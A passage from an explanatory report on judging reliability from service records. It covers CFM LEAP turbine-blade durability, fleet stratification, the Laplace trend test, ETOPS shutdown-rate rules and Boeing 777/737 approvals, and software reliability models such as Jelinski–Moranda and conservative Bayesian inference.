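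The usual comparison with the LEAP's predecessor, the CFM56, is also somewhat unfair. Early CFM56-5B engines lasted about 6,500 cycles before their first removal. Low- and medium-thrust versions could exceed 20,000, but only after two major upgrade programs. Airlines still have reason to complain, since The Air Current reports that the LEAP stayed on wing for far less time than they had been led to expect.

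### What the LEAP's new parts have achieved so far

CFM's main remedy is a "durability kit" of new high-pressure turbine parts, including a redesigned blade. According to ME News' *FAA and EASA certify more durable CFM LEAP HPT hardware*, the company tested the kit with artificial dust it developed with geologists, and says these tests reproduced the blade wear that airlines were seeing. Earlier tests had not reproduced it. Stéphane Cueille, the head of Safran Aircraft Engines, told FlightGlobal that a test needs the "right dust" with the "right cycle".

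A separate change, the reverse bleed system, cools the fuel nozzles after shutdown to prevent coking. CFM International's *CFM Secures Certification for LEAP-1B Durability Upgrades* (2026) reports that 40 percent of the LEAP-1A fleet had the kit and 70 percent had the bleed system in July 2026. Regulators had just certified the kit for the LEAP-1B, and CFM expected to switch production to it in early 2027. The company says the kit will double the LEAP-1B's time on wing in hot and harsh environments.

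That is a forecast, and the LEAP-1A's record is still too short to test a similar claim, that its new blades last twice as long as the old ones. According to mba Aviation (2025), the new blades reached the field in the last quarter of 2024. At the 2,000 or so cycles a year that Aircraft Commerce considers typical, even the earliest would have flown only about 4,000 cycles by October 2026, around the age at which the old blades began cracking. A good record so far, especially from the Gulf, would be encouraging but could not confirm the claim.

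EASA lets airlines stop the repeated inspections once they have replaced all the old blades. This shows that the regulator trusts the new design, but it does not measure how long the new blades last.

AIN's *CFM Certifies Leap 1B Engine Durability Kits To Boost Time on Wing* (2026) reports CFM's estimate that the kit and bleed system together deliver up to 80 percent of the planned improvement in durability. CFM expects the rest to come from other measures, such as washing engines with foam. GE Aerospace says similar upgrades more than doubled the time on wing of its larger GEnx engine in harsh environments, and gives the example of a single engine in the Middle East that had passed 4,000 cycles.

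Changes in where airlines fly could also distort the results. Aviation Week's *Flight Friday* found that almost all groups of engines flew fewer cycles in March 2026 than a year earlier, after war broke out in the Middle East. If LEAP engines made fewer takeoffs from the region's dusty airports, blade damage across the fleet would slow even without the kit.

### Comparing fleets fairly

The simplest remedy is to stratify, or compare engines only with others that do similar work. For example, a manufacturer might introduce a new blade and send most of the first batch to dusty regions, where airlines need it most.

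| | Old blade | New blade |
|---|---|---|
| Mild regions | 40 failures in 800,000 flights (0.05 per 1,000) | 8 in 200,000 (0.04) |
| Dusty regions | 40 failures in 200,000 flights (0.20 per 1,000) | 120 in 800,000 (0.15) |
| All regions | 80 failures in 1,000,000 flights (0.080 per 1,000) | 128 in 1,000,000 (0.128) |

The new blade's overall failure rate is 60 percent higher than the old blade's, although its rate is lower both in dusty regions and elsewhere. Its overall rate is higher only because 80 percent of its flights are in dusty regions, compared with 20 percent of the old blade's.

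To get a single number for each blade, the manufacturer can standardize the rates by averaging the regional rates with the same mix of flights for both blades. With half the flights in each kind of region, the old blade's rate is 0.125 per 1,000 flights and the new blade's is 0.095, or 24 percent lower. These rates depend on the mix chosen. With the old blade's own mix, they are 0.080 for the old blade and 0.062 for the new one.

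Standardizing removes the distortion but not the effects of chance. Combining the two regions statistically gives a 95 percent interval for the new blade's effect, from 45 percent fewer failures to 5 percent more. The manufacturer can dismiss the apparent 60 percent increase, but it can't yet be sure the new blade is better.

A small airline may have too few failures to calculate a rate for each group. It can instead work out how many failures it would have had at the whole fleet's rates. Suppose it has flown the old blade 20,000 times in mild regions and 10,000 times in dusty ones. It should expect 1 failure in the mild regions and 2 in the dusty ones, or 3 in total. If it had 4, the ratio of actual to expected failures is 1.33, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.4, so the airline has little reason to think it is doing anything wrong.

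Stratifying becomes impractical when many things differ at once, since ten yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 groups. A proportional-hazards model handles them together by assuming that each factor multiplies a common hazard curve:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard at age *t* for an engine in standard conditions. Each *x* describes how the engine is used, for example 1 for a dusty region and 0 for a mild one, and each *b* is estimated from the data. If dust doubles the hazard and high thrust multiplies it by 1.5, an engine exposed to both has three times the standard hazard.

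The basic model assumes that dust has the same proportional effect at every age. That is doubtful for turbine blades, because new blades in dusty regions have no more blocked holes than new blades elsewhere. A model fitted to young engines could therefore show almost no effect of dust, even if the effect later became severe. A better version replaces the fixed label "dusty region" with a running count of dusty takeoffs, similar to EASA's critical departures. The count also works for engines that move between regions.

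Time on wing and hazard are also easy to confuse. If dust shortens every blade's life by 30 percent and the Weibull β is 3, the hazard at any given age rises by a factor of (1/0.7)³, or about 2.9. But once airlines have replaced enough blades for their ages to be mixed, failures per flight are only 43 percent higher.

### When the first operators are unlike the later ones

All these methods need some engines in each kind of service. Suppose a new engine has the old blade's failure rates from the table, and only 5 percent of its early flights are in dusty regions. Its overall failure rate will be about 0.058 per 1,000 flights. If the dusty share later grows to 40 percent, the rate will rise to 0.11, even though the engines are no worse.

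The manufacturer could forecast this rise if it knew the failure rate in dusty regions. But only 5,000 of 100,000 early flights would be there, with one expected failure. If exactly one occurred, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate there would be 0.95 per 1,000 flights, nearly five times the true value. If no early flights were in dusty regions, the manufacturer would have no rate for them to put into the average, and any estimate from a proportional-hazards model would be a guess.

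Cueille argues that the LEAP, by contrast, entered harsh conditions much earlier than previous engines because it sold rapidly worldwide. That would make its early record look worse than an older engine's, but it would also have exposed the problem sooner. Cueille's company makes the engine, so he has an interest in this explanation, though it is plausible.

If one airline makes all the dusty flights, even a large number of them may not be enough to separate the effect of dust from the effects of the airline's maintenance, use of reduced thrust and rules for shutting down an engine. An airline with bases in both dusty and less dusty climates would provide a better comparison, as would leased engines that move between operators.

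Engineers can also use the ratio of failure rates in dusty climates to those in mild ones from an older engine. For the LEAP, the CFM56 would have been the obvious choice, but its ratio could have been too low, because the LEAP runs much hotter and a blocked cooling hole may well do more damage.

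## How to judge a service record whose rate is still changing

Even if every engine in a fleet does similar work, an analyst has to decide how much of the fleet's record still reflects its current failure rate. Old failures may come from faults that the manufacturer has since corrected, but recent months alone may contain very few failures. A sensible first step is to check whether the rate has changed.

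### The Laplace trend test

The Laplace test asks whether failures cluster toward the beginning or the end of a record. If the rate is constant, *n* failures in a total exposure *T* behave like *n* points scattered at random between 0 and *T*. Their average position, *t̄*, should be close to *T*/2, with a standard deviation of *T*/√(12*n*). The test statistic is

*U* = (*t̄* − *T*/2) / (*T*/√(12*n*))

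A positive *U* means the failures came late and the rate is rising, while a negative *U* means the rate is falling. If the rate is constant, *U* lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time. When the record ends at a failure, the analyst leaves that failure out of *n* and *t̄* but uses its time as *T*.

The machine that ran for 500, 300, 200, 120, 60 and 20 hours between failures has a record of 1,200 hours. Its first five failures came at an average of 920 hours, so *U* is (920 − 600)/155, or 2.07. With the gaps reversed, the average is 280 hours and *U* is −2.07.

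For a fleet, *T* should be accumulated flying hours rather than calendar time. If a growing fleet flies twice as many hours in its second year as in its first, two thirds of its failures will fall in the second year even at a constant failure rate. A test based on dates could then wrongly indicate that the engines are getting worse.

A small *U* is weak evidence that the rate is constant. If the rate falls steadily to half its starting value, the average failure comes 44 percent of the way through the record instead of 50 percent. The test needs about 100 failures to have an even chance of detecting a shift that small. It can also miss a rate that falls and then rises, because early and late failures balance each other. A clear trend may come from ageing, redesign or a change of routes, so the analyst still has to sort the failures by cause.

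### Did the Boeing 777's engines improve?

The Laplace test needs the time of every failure, which manufacturers seldom publish. An analyst who has only totals can still compare the latest period with the whole record. Boeing's *Extended Range Operations* (2006) reports 64 engine shutdowns in 802,200 ETOPS flights by 777s between June 1995 and March 2006. Seven of those shutdowns occurred in the last 12 months, which had 153,900 flights.

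If the rate per flight had been constant, the last year's expected share would have been

64 × 153,900 / 802,200 = 12.3 shutdowns

If the rate were constant, each of the 64 shutdowns would have had a 19.2 percent chance of falling in the last year. The standard deviation of that year's count would then be √(64 × 0.192 × 0.808), or 3.15, so the shortfall of 5.3 is about 1.7 standard deviations. A constant rate would produce seven or fewer shutdowns in the last year about 6 percent of the time.

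The rate fell from 8.8 per 100,000 flights to 4.5 in the last year. This suggests improvement but does not prove it, because the 95 percent interval for the change runs from an 80 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. Boeing also gives rates of 0.004 per 1,000 engine-hours for the whole period and 0.003 for the last year, but both are rounded, so the unrounded figures could show anything from no change to a 44 percent fall.

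The calculation is fair only if nobody chose the period because it looked good. Boeing used the latest 12 months, a standard choice. If each year had a 6 percent chance of looking this good, an analyst who searched ten separate years would find at least one such year nearly half the time.

The shutdowns that matter most for ETOPS are even harder to judge. Seven of the 64 happened in the part of a flight far from a diversion airport, and none of the seven was in the last year. If the rate were constant, the chance of having none in the last year would be about 22 percent.

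For another 153,900 flights, the forecast is 12 shutdowns based on the rate over the whole record and 7 based on the rate over the last year. Planning for 12 would be more cautious. If 12 did occur, that would not prove the engines had become worse again, since chance could easily account for the difference between 7 and 12.

### How long a window to use

A longer period of service contains more failures, so it gives a more precise average, but it mixes old conditions with new ones. Suppose a fleet flies 20,000 engine-hours a month and had 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours until three months ago, when a bad modification doubled the rate to 0.04.

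| Window | Expected shutdowns | Expected rate per 1,000 hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 months | 2.4 | 0.040 | 65% |
| Last 6 months | 3.6 | 0.030 | 53% |
| Last 12 months | 6.0 | 0.025 | 41% |
| Last 36 months | 15.6 | 0.022 | 25% |

Only the three-month window gives the right rate on average, but it contains just two or three shutdowns, so chance could easily hide the change. The three-year window gives the most precise estimate, but it is also the most misleading. When the rate changes steadily and flying hours are level, a 12-month average lags the current rate by about six months.

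Aviation regulators have settled on a 12-month window for measuring engine shutdown rates. In its ETOPS rule, the FAA (2007) explains that manufacturers and airlines divide the number of shutdowns in the last 12 months by the engine-hours in the same period. Each month they add the newest month's data and drop the oldest.

The limits depend on how far from a diversion airport an aircraft may fly, measured in minutes of flying time on one engine. FAA regulations set the limits for the world fleet, meaning every aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine. FAA guidance gives somewhat higher rates at which a single airline must investigate its own operation.

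| Permitted flying time from an airport | World-fleet limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline must investigate above |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The 120-minute limit drops to 0.02 once airlines have made the corrections required for approval.

A single shutdown changes these averages much more in a small fleet than in a large one. In the FAA's example, 100 twin-engine aircraft flying 10 hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, so they could have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such aircraft accumulate 73,000 hours, so one shutdown raises their rate to 0.014 for a year. The rate then drops to zero when that month leaves the window, even if nothing about the engines has changed.

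If the ten-aircraft fleet has a true rate of 0.005, half the limit, it still has a 31 percent chance of at least one shutdown in a year, which would put its observed rate above 0.01. Reaching the airline threshold of 0.02 takes two shutdowns, which has about a 5 percent chance of happening. The higher threshold therefore prevents many false alarms. But if the true rate is 0.02, the fleet has a 23 percent chance of a year with no shutdowns.

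The FAA says it will not withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. It looks at the causes, and may act if several shutdowns point to a common fault in the airline's maintenance or operations. For a small fleet, examining causes is more sensible than relying on the average rate, because two shutdowns with the same cause can reveal a problem that the rate cannot.

### What 250,000 engine-hours can show

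When the FAA issued its first ETOPS guidance in 1985, manufacturers were seeking approval for aircraft that airlines already flew, so the agency could base its decisions on service records. It normally expected the world fleet to have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, but it could accept fewer if other evidence compensated. Approval for 180 minutes also required a year of experience at 120 minutes.

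The required 250,000 hours give only a rough estimate of the shutdown rate. At the 180-minute target of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, there would be five shutdowns in that time on average, and the 95 percent interval for a rate based on five shutdowns is about 0.006 to 0.047. An engine that appeared to meet the target exactly could be shutting down more than twice as often.

The total also doesn't show how old the engines are. If 100 engines share 250,000 hours equally, each has flown only 2,500. Suppose each engine has one part that wears out, with a Weibull shape β of 5 and a characteristic life η of 10,000 hours. The next table gives the expected number of original parts that have failed in fleets with the same total hours.

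| Engines | Hours on each | Original parts expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 16 |

When a fleet of 100 engines reaches 250,000 hours in total, each engine has run for an average of only 2,500 hours. If the engines have run equally, there is about a 90 percent chance that no part will have failed, although 63 of the 100 parts would fail by 10,000 hours. A fleet of 25 engines would reach the same total with 10,000 hours on each engine, which would take two and a half years at 4,000 hours a year. Adding more engines would bring the fleet to 250,000 hours sooner, but would provide less evidence about old parts.

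An airline or regulator should therefore ask for the distribution of ages as well as the total.

The 250,000-hour minimum remained in force in September 2026 for manufacturers that seek approval through service experience. The FAA may still reduce it. A manufacturer can instead seek approval before the aircraft enters service, or combine service experience with extra design work and testing.

### Approving the 777 without a service record

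Boeing asked for the 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day in airline service, before it had any service experience. The FAA had no procedure for this, so in 1994 it wrote special conditions for the aircraft. The agency explained its reasoning and revised the conditions in a 2003 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

The special conditions had five elements:

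- **Design for reliability.** Boeing had to design the propulsion system to avoid faults that could shut down an engine.
- **Lessons learned.** It had to review problems on its earlier aircraft and explain how the new design avoided them.
- **Test requirements.** One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and an aircraft with each type had to make 1,000 flights.
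- **Demonstrated reliability.** Failures during flight tests could be no more frequent or serious than the FAA would expect on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
- **Problem tracking.** Boeing had to report and correct faults promptly, including those that appeared after approval.

The FAA considered no single element sufficient, but it accepted the combination as a substitute for service experience. It acknowledged that design and testing could not guarantee the same reliability.

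The flight test alone could not have established a low shutdown rate. If 1,000 flights averaged an hour and a half, the two engines would accumulate 3,000 engine-hours. An engine with a shutdown rate of 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the 180-minute limit of 0.02, would have a 55 percent chance of completing the test without a shutdown. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit would take about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

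A failure in the 1,000-flight test would have been much more informative than a success, because an acceptable engine is very unlikely to have a serious design failure in so few flights. Even one would suggest that the aircraft was not ready. None of the three original engine types had a major failure in its test, but other certification tests revealed several design problems, and the FAA approved the aircraft on condition that the manufacturers corrected them.

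The 3,000-cycle figure came from Boeing data indicating that 95 percent of new significant failure modes appeared on propulsion systems with no more than 3,000 cycles. The FAA still considered this valid in 2003. But the percentage depends partly on how many older engines Boeing had observed. If few had flown beyond 3,000 cycles, most of the failure modes Boeing knew about would have been early ones anyway.

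### The 777's first years

The 777 entered service with Pratt & Whitney engines in June 1995. General Electric's GE90 and the Rolls-Royce Trent received ETOPS approval in October 1996. None of the three engine types had an in-flight shutdown for at least a year, but their 12-month average shutdown rates then rose.

| Engine | Peak 12-month rate per 1,000 engine-hours | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | 0.018 | October 1996 |
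| Rolls-Royce Trent | 0.016 | December 1997 |
| General Electric GE90 | 0.021 | July 1998 |

The FAA concluded that the rates had stayed within the 0.02 standard, though the GE90 was slightly over it for a month. These peaks came from only a few shutdowns. The Pratt & Whitney figure seems to rest on two, in August and October 1996. The first happened after someone left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line during an upgrade of the fleet, so the corrective work had apparently introduced a new fault. The FAA's summary links the second shutdown to the same problem.

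The FAA also looked at problems other than in-flight shutdowns. It listed 24 early problems on the three engine types and labeled only eight of them as in-flight shutdowns. The others include diversions, abandoned takeoffs, and oil leaks that crews or mechanics noticed in time. If all 24 had stopped an engine in flight, the shutdown rate would have been about three times as high.

Counting near misses gives an analyst more events to work with and can reveal a fault before it causes a shutdown. However, the count is easier to distort than a count of shutdowns. It may rise because a manufacturer has begun to encourage reporting, and it combines ordinary delays with more worrying events, such as a cracked gearbox housing. It is most useful as a prompt to examine individual causes.

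### What the tests had missed

When the FAA reviewed the 3,000-cycle ground tests, it found that a more thorough teardown could have revealed most of the failure modes that affected the 777's engines early in service. The manufacturers had taken the test engines apart voluntarily, but no rule required them to investigate how damage they classed as minor might progress.

In 2003 the FAA began requiring a complete teardown. Engineers had to analyze whether any abnormal condition could shut down an engine, and correct it if necessary. This change should help, but the FAA made its judgment after it knew which parts had failed. Engineers looking at a newly tested engine may see many small marks and have to guess which will grow.

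The agency was more doubtful about the 1,000-flight aircraft test. It concluded that such limited experience was "not really sufficient to evaluate end-of-life wear-out failure modes". Putting all the flights on one aircraft therefore had little benefit, so the agency allowed Boeing to spread them over several. Each engine made fewer flights as a result, but the test gave more information about differences between engines.

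The original rules had also required the test aircraft to fly at least 500 cycles with an aged engine, normally the one from the 3,000-cycle test. Boeing reported nine problems during those flights and argued that all of them came from variation in manufacturing and assembly, not from age. The FAA dropped the requirement in return for better inspection. It also stopped treating the aircraft test as a demonstration of reliability and instead used it to show that the aircraft could fly long routes and divert safely.

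Only 91 of the 1,000 original test flights lasted two hours or more, so the testing gave little exposure to faults that develop in a long, cold cruise.

Looking for wear during testing can reveal a weakness before airlines encounter it in service. In 2019, during ground tests of the GE9X engine for the new Boeing 777X, General Electric found that a component of the stator vanes in the high-pressure compressor was wearing faster than expected. It redesigned the part, and the aircraft's first flight slipped to January 2020. The discovery did not establish how long the new part would last in service.

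### The 737's first 30,000 hours

The FAA got a clearer warning about good early records from the Boeing 737 Next Generation, which entered service in December 1997 with CFM56-7 engines. Boeing had tested the propulsion system for 3,000 cycles on the ground but had not done the 1,000-flight test. The FAA agreed to consider 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours instead of 250,000, partly because the engine's predecessor had been reliable and the 777 program had gone well.

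The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. After 45 days in service, its dispatch reliability was 98.96 percent, better than that of any earlier Boeing aircraft. Dispatch reliability measures how rarely technical faults delay or cancel departures, so it doesn't show how often engines stop in flight.

The first shutdown came on 9 May, at roughly 30,000 engine-hours. Another followed that month, then three in June and one in July. By the end of June, the rate was 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 0.05 limit. The six shutdowns had three causes, and the fleet was accumulating hours so quickly that new shutdowns occurred before engineers could correct the known faults.

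The clean start had been much weaker evidence than it looked.

| True shutdown rate per 1,000 hours | Chance of none in 15,000 hours | Chance of none in 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 74% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 47% | 22% |
| 0.085 | 28% | 8% |

An engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the limit would have had an almost even chance of reaching 15,000 hours without a shutdown. At the peak rate, the chance would still have been more than one in four.

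The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service. By then the fleet had flown more than 300,000 engine-hours, and the rate had fallen to 0.020 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, which corresponds to the same six shutdowns over many more hours. The later flying is good evidence that reliability improved, beyond the effect of averaging the early shutdowns over more hours. If the fleet had about 80,000 hours when the sixth shutdown occurred, it then flew about 220,000 more without another. Even at a rate of 0.020 per 1,000 hours, the chance of that would be only about 1 percent.

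A Laplace test also indicates a falling rate. If the six shutdowns came at an average of about 50,000 hours in a record of 300,000, *U* is about −2.8. At the end of June, however, the record had suggested a rising rate. All five shutdowns by then had occurred in the second half of roughly 59,000 hours, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time with a constant rate. Both findings are plausible, because the faults took some time to appear and engineers then corrected them.

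The FAA argued that if it had approved the aircraft before the first shutdown, Boeing's reporting system would have allowed the agency to act quickly. It could have ordered design changes or withdrawn the approval. That is a reasonable defense of problem tracking, though some aircraft might still have flown far from an airport during the worst months.

Current rules retain much of this approach. For early approval of an engine, the FAA's *Section 33.201* requires at least 3,000 cycles of ground testing and three simulated diversions of the maximum length. Once a twin-engine aircraft approved this way enters service, its manufacturer must keep the FAA's special tracking system in place for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours, and until the 12-month shutdown rate is within the limit and the FAA judges it stable. The regulation does not specify a statistical test for stability or a minimum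 age for the oldest engines, so both are matters of judgment.

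## Software failures and the effect of each new release

The program running on an engine's control computer can't wear out the way the computer can. Every copy is identical and stays the same until someone changes it. A program still has a failure rate because it may contain mistakes that cause a failure only when particular inputs arrive, and nobody can predict exactly when they will.

### How unchanged software comes to have a failure rate

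Let *U* be the set of inputs on which a program fails, and *P*(*D*) the chance that a given use involves input *D*. The probability of failure per use is then

Σ *P*(*D*), added up over every *D* in *U*

The program's design determines *U*, and its users determine *P*(*D*). Suppose a navigation program fails on one in 1,000 approaches to very high airports. An airline that makes 1 percent of its approaches to such airports will have one failure per 100,000 approaches. If another airline uses the same program but makes half its approaches there, it will have one failure per 2,000.

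Engineers can partly account for the harsh conditions an engine has faced by counting its hot or dusty takeoffs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software has no comparable measure of stress. A metal part that survives a 10 percent overload will probably survive the normal load, but a program may handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost identical.

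A software fault can also look like wear-out. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all alternating-current power, because a software counter in the generator controls would overflow. Switching the power off and on again reset the counter.

### The Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall models

Hardware growth models such as Duane and Crow's describe a trend in failures. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda's software model of 1972 starts instead from the number of faults, *N*. Each fault causes failures at the same constant rate, φ. After every failure, programmers immediately remove the fault responsible and add no new one. Before the *i*th failure, *N* − *i* + 1 faults remain, so the failure rate is

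λᵢ = φ(*N* − *i* + 1)

With 100 faults and a φ of 0.1 per 1,000 hours, the program starts at 10 failures per 1,000 hours. Each fix lowers the rate by 0.1, so after 50 fixes the rate is 5. The expected wait for the next failure is 1/λᵢ, which is 100 hours at first, 200 hours after 50 fixes and 10,000 hours for the last fault. To fit the model, an engineer finds the *N* and φ that make the observed waits most probable. If the waits are not getting longer, the best estimate of *N* is infinite.

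Real faults differ in how often they cause failures. The next table compares the program with 100 equal faults to one with the same initial failure rate, where 10 large faults account for 90 percent of that rate. Programmers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure.

| Running time | Failures per 1,000 hours, 100 equal faults | Failures per 1,000 hours, 10 large and 90 small faults |
|---|---|---|
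| 0 hours | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 hours | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 hours | 6.1 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| 20,000 hours | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 hours | 0.07 | 0.57 |

With unequal faults, the failure rate falls by about 90 percent in the first 5,000 hours but by less than half in the next 45,000. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

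Bev Littlewood and John Verrall's 1973 model drops the assumptions that all faults are equal and that every fix works. It treats the failure rate after each fix as a random draw from a gamma distribution with mean α/ψ(*i*), where ψ(*i*) normally grows with the number of fixes. The program therefore tends to improve, but any draw can be higher than the one before. If α is 2 and ψ rises by 10 percent, the average rate falls by 9 percent, yet there is a 46 percent chance that the fix makes the program less reliable. A larger α makes such setbacks rarer.

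No single growth model is accurate for every program. Littlewood and Strigini recommend trying several on a program's own failure data and checking which has predicted best so far. Even the model that has predicted best extrapolates from the past. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the trend in disengagements, when human drivers take over from self-driving cars, is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

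### Adams's 5,000-year faults

Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM products showed that many software faults rarely cause trouble. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults appear only when many customers run the same software. Across 1,000 installations, one of these faults would cause an error about once every five years.

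Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for problems they had not yet had. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which users discovered early in a program's life. For most faults found after hundreds of months of use, he thought a typical customer would do better to wait until the problem occurred before installing the fix.

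Fixes can introduce new faults. Removing a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If the fix has a 1 in 100 chance of adding a fault that causes a failure every 10 years, it adds 0.001 failures a year on average, five times as many as it prevents. The same risk would be well worth taking to remove a fault that causes a failure every year. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's study as evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because by then a fix is as likely to do harm as good.

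This reasoning accounts for how often a fault causes failures but not how serious they are. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulates about 460 years of running time annually, so it would encounter a 5,000-year fault about once every 11 years. If the fault could cause a crash, waiting for it to appear would be indefensible. Security faults are another exception, because an attacker can supply the input that triggers them.

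### Why a clean record supports only modest claims

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether failure-free operation could ever show that software met such a target. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and described an assessor's initial beliefs about it with two numbers, *a* and *b*. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another *t* hours without one is

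[(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]^*a*

An assessor with no initial opinion sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0. The probability that a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure will run for another *t* is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. The assessor would therefore need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 250 years to accumulate that many.

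Strong initial beliefs about a program's reliability would shorten the test, but those beliefs need evidence too. If the target is an even chance of running a million hours without failure and the test lasts only 1,000 hours, the assessor must essentially believe before the test that the program meets the target. A developer's past success adds little evidence. If ten earlier programs all met the target and the assessor had no other information, the next one would still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it.

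A change to the program weakens the evidence further. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount, and the hours run before the fix provide no evidence about a fault it introduced. The only way they saw to gain confidence in the fix was to run the modified program for a long time without a failure. When an engine is redesigned, its earlier service hours are still evidence about the unchanged parts, but a change to one part of a program can disrupt another, for example by overwriting its memory. Separating software functions physically, or protecting each one's memory, makes it easier to argue that a change has not affected the rest of the program.

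The Boeing 737 had flown for decades before the 737 MAX introduced MCAS, a flight-control function that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Because earlier 737s did not have MCAS, their service record provided no evidence about it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the MAX as an example of how badly wrong a safety assessment made before service can be.

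In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their argument but denied that it set one numerical limit for all software. They noted that faster computers now allow much more simulated testing. The test results depend more on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the automatic checks recognize a failure.

### How much of the record survives a change

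Most assessors start with some opinion. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the most pessimistic result that any set of detailed beliefs consistent with those statements could give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach.

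Suppose an assessor's confidence that a program's failure probability per use is no higher than *y* is 1 − α. After *n* uses without a failure, the expected failure probability is at most

[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − α) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿα] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − α) + (1 − *z*)ⁿα]

where *z* is whatever failure probability above *y* makes the result worst. Strigini (2025) uses the example of newly certified airliners, 90 percent of which have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight. If nothing at all is known about the other 10 percent, the formula gives these limits:

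| Accident-free flights | Upper limit on the expected accident probability per flight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 7 million |

A million flights are too few to establish a probability of 1 in 10 million on their own. But they make it very unlikely that the airliner is one of the bad ones, so the limit is close to the original claim. The result is no more reliable than the evidence for the 90 percent.

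*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to a new program that replaces an old one. In its example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old program's failure probability is at most 0.001 and 90 percent sure that the new program is no worse. Before any testing, the new program's expected failure probability could still be as high as 0.11. The last column below assumes that the assessor is also 50 percent sure that the old program had no faults that could cause a failure.

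| Failure-free tests of the new program | Upper limit | Upper limit if the old program may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

The middle column never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new program passes, because under the stated beliefs both programs could have exactly that failure probability. This floor disappears if a program might have no faults. That can be a reasonable belief about a short, simple program, though it would make little sense for a turbine blade, which will eventually wear out.

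Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old program's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new program is certainly no worse. Suppose the old program has a 90 percent chance of a failure probability of 0.0001 and a 10 percent chance of 0.1. After 100 clean tests, an assessor who applied those figures to the new program would expect a failure probability of about 0.0001. If the new program's developers had in fact reduced the bad case from 0.1 to 0.01, the expected figure would be nearly five times as high, because the tests are much less likely to expose the milder fault.

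Confidence in a new release also depends on the reason for believing it is an improvement. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, showed that under some earlier assumptions, more failure-free experience with the old system could eventually reduce confidence in the new one. A general belief that new systems tend to be better does not imply that a particular new system can match an exceptionally good predecessor.

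The problem disappears if the assessor's confidence in the improvement, φ, is the same however good the old system was. Adding an independent safety monitor might justify this, since the new system should then fail dangerously only on inputs that also defeated the old one. If the old system has a very long clean record, the confidence that the new one's failure probability is at most *p* is at least

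φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where *n* is the number of failure-free uses of the new system and ε is a stricter level that the assessor thinks both systems probably meet. With a φ of 95 percent, a *p* of 0.001 and an ε of 0.0001, confidence starts at 95 percent and reaches 98 percent after 1,000 uses. An assessor with no old record who started at 80 percent would reach only 91 percent.

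The old record may still count after a small, well-analyzed change, but it can't raise confidence in the new system above φ before that system has been used. Many updates would not qualify, because they are meant to add features or improve performance rather than safety.

### Aviation guidance and "proven in use"

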